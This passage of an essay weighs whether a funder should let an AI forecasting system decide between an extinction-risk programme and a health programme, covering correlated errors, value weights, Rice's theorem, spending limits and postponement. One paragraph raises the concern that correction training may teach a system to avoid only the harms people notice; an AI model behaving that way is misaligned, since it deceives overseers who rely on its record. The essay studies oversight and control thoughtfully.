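which is still about 0.018 for 100 copies. With independent errors it would be 0.002.

Copying an AI also copies its mistakes. Gwern counts it as an advantage that developers can copy a Go program, while a human champion needs at least 15 years of training. But if 1,000 funders with similar choices consult copies of one system, and the true *p* is 0.48, they may all fund programmes that do harm. Each grant would raise the risk of extinction by four in a billion, and all 1,000 together by four in a million. Advisers who made unrelated mistakes would probably have steered some of the money elsewhere.

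### Whose values the system uses

The reported figure of 40,000 lives is calculated by giving future lives the same weight as present ones. If the system gave each future life less than about 5% of the weight of a present one, the health programme would rank higher at the same *p* of 0.52. Forecasting skill cannot determine which weight is right.

Stenseke argues that a learning system needs a measure of success before it can learn, so its developers have to answer much of the moral question in advance. A system could try to infer the funder's values from earlier grants, but a funder who has never weighed living people against 10^13 future ones has left little evidence of how they would do it. If the system instead chose a weight for future people by its own reasoning, the funder would need some reason to accept it, and a good forecasting record wouldn't provide one.

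This also limits the benefit of applying one standard throughout. A system that gives future lives the wrong weight will make the same mistake every time, while a committee whose members weigh them differently will make inconsistent decisions, but their mistakes may partly offset each other. Stenseke adds that we may be unable to tell whether a limited agent's harmful act came from incompetence or from wrongdoing if we don't know which standard the agent could reasonably have met. The funder would face the same question after a bad grant, and the remedy would depend on the answer.

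The funder can avoid some of this by asking for conditional answers. A system could report that the risk programme has the higher expected value if *p* is 0.52 and a future life counts for more than 5% of a present one. The funder would then choose that weight and take responsibility for it.

### Checking a system before trusting it

A proof beforehand that the system will never approve a harmful grant would help, but *Rice's theorem*, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, seems to rule this out. The theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property.

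The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever approve a forbidden grant. We could take any other program and build a new one that runs it, then approves a forbidden grant if it stops. Checking the new program would tell us whether the original stops, which no algorithm can determine in every case. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model with external memory can simulate any computer program, so the theorem applies to AI systems of that kind.

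The theorem excludes a checker that works for every program, but the funder needs to check only one, which its developers can design to be easy to check. For example, a small payment program could refuse any transfer above $100,000 or to anyone outside an approved list. Programmers can prove that it enforces these rules whatever the AI system recommends, provided the system has no other way to move the money. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could greatly expand the range of software that people can formally verify.

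Limits on running time and input length remove the theoretical obstacle too, because a checker could in principle try every case. This is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4,699 different 1,000-word messages. Developers therefore need a system with enough structure to support a shorter proof, and today's large language models mostly lack that structure.

Even a proof about the whole program would not establish whether a grant raises the risk of extinction, because that depends on laboratories, governments and discoveries that are not in the code. A proof could establish that the system follows its model correctly, but if the model contains a wrong *p*, the system will still approve the wrong grant. Rice's theorem is therefore a weak argument against delegation in general. Limits on what the system may do are often provable, and proving that its choices are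 good is hard mostly because we don't know enough about the world.

#### Keeping the power to stop

Limits help most when people can still act on what they learn. The funder could release the 10 million dollars in 100 payments and stop after any of them. But capping spending is a poor way to limit harm. Publishing the virus catalogue might cost almost nothing, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. The limits therefore have to cover kinds of action as well as amounts of money.

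Stopping can also become harder over time. Barak and Edelman note that the benefits of an AI CEO's strategy might come only to users who keep following it. In that case, a funder who paused halfway would lose the expected benefit, and poor results so far would not prove that the strategy was failing. Staff who used to evaluate grants may also leave or lose practice. After ten years, the funder might still have the legal right to overrule the system but have no one able to judge when to do so.

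A further drawback of correcting a system after its mistakes come to light is that developers can train it only on the mistakes they discover. This training may teach it to avoid harm, or merely to avoid the kinds of harm that people notice. Auditors can look for the difference when harm appears within weeks, but if the harm would take decades to appear, a system that avoids harm and one that avoids only noticeable harm would have the same record until then.

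### Waiting for better systems

Postponing avoids relying on today's systems, but it is worthwhile only if a later system could change the decision. Suppose again that a ten-year delay reduces the risk programme's effect by a tenth. If the funder expects the better system to report either 0.51 or 0.53, the money will go to the risk programme either way, and waiting loses 4,000 lives. If the report is equally likely to be 0.48 or 0.56, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 108,000 = 55,000 lives, more than the 40,000 from giving now. The average report is 0.52 in both examples, so the benefit comes entirely from the chance of changing the decision.

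A funder with a range for *p* has a weaker guarantee. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good supports looking at free evidence before deciding. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, explains that the theorem fails for people with imprecise probabilities, partly because new evidence can widen a range instead of narrowing it. Molinari also shows that rational people with imprecise probabilities defer to their informed selves, so evidence is still valuable in another form. That supports listening to the funder's later, better-informed judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement will be worth waiting for.

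Faster systems won't necessarily be better informed about *p*. DiGiovanni thinks it's plausible that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos would let us compare some actions, but says they seem really hard to obtain. DiGiovanni also rejects leaving the problem to the future as a general solution, partly because we can't control our influence on later events precisely enough. An AI system might shorten the wait for evidence by designing experiments and finding records that nobody has examined, but it could not observe the results of a 50-year programme in five years.

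The funder also needs a test, chosen in advance, for whether the better system has arrived. High scores on three-month questions won't show that it has. Without a test, the funder could wait forever, since an even better system will always be on the way.

### When each arrangement is defensible

Following advice is reasonable if a person can check the steps that decide the verdict, or if no error the adviser is likely to make would change it. If the funder had good evidence that the system's estimates of *p* were never wrong by more than 0.02, any estimate above 0.521 would justify choosing the risk programme. The system's estimate of 0.52 falls just short of that, and no such evidence exists. The system is more useful if it suggests changes to the programme, such as showing the catalogue only to vetted laboratories, because people can examine the reasoning and see whether the changes make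 the choice less sensitive to *p*.

If the funder has to choose today and finds no such improvement, following the report can still be a reasonable private bet, provided there is some reason to think the system's guesses are better than the funder's own. The health programme's staff would not have to accept that bet as a reason for the decision.

Limited delegation suits decisions that recur often, show their results soon and do little lasting damage when they go wrong. The funder could let a system decide which districts receive the health programme's money, one million dollars at a time, and compare deaths there with deaths in similar districts. If one payment achieved nothing, the programme would fail to prevent about 200 deaths. That is a serious loss, but the funder could see it and stop. Separate software should enforce the limits, and people should keep making some of the allocations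 themselves so that they remain able to take over. Decisions about who may see the virus catalogue don't meet these conditions, because a single mistaken disclosure could be permanent.

Postponing the choice is defensible if the funder can name the evidence that might change it, expects that evidence early enough to use, and can protect the grant's money and purpose in the meantime. For the risk programme, the funder could wait two years for a pilot with harmless viruses to test whether vetted laboratories develop vaccines faster and keep the data secure. The funder should write down now which results would favour each programme and where the money will go if the pilot is inconclusive.
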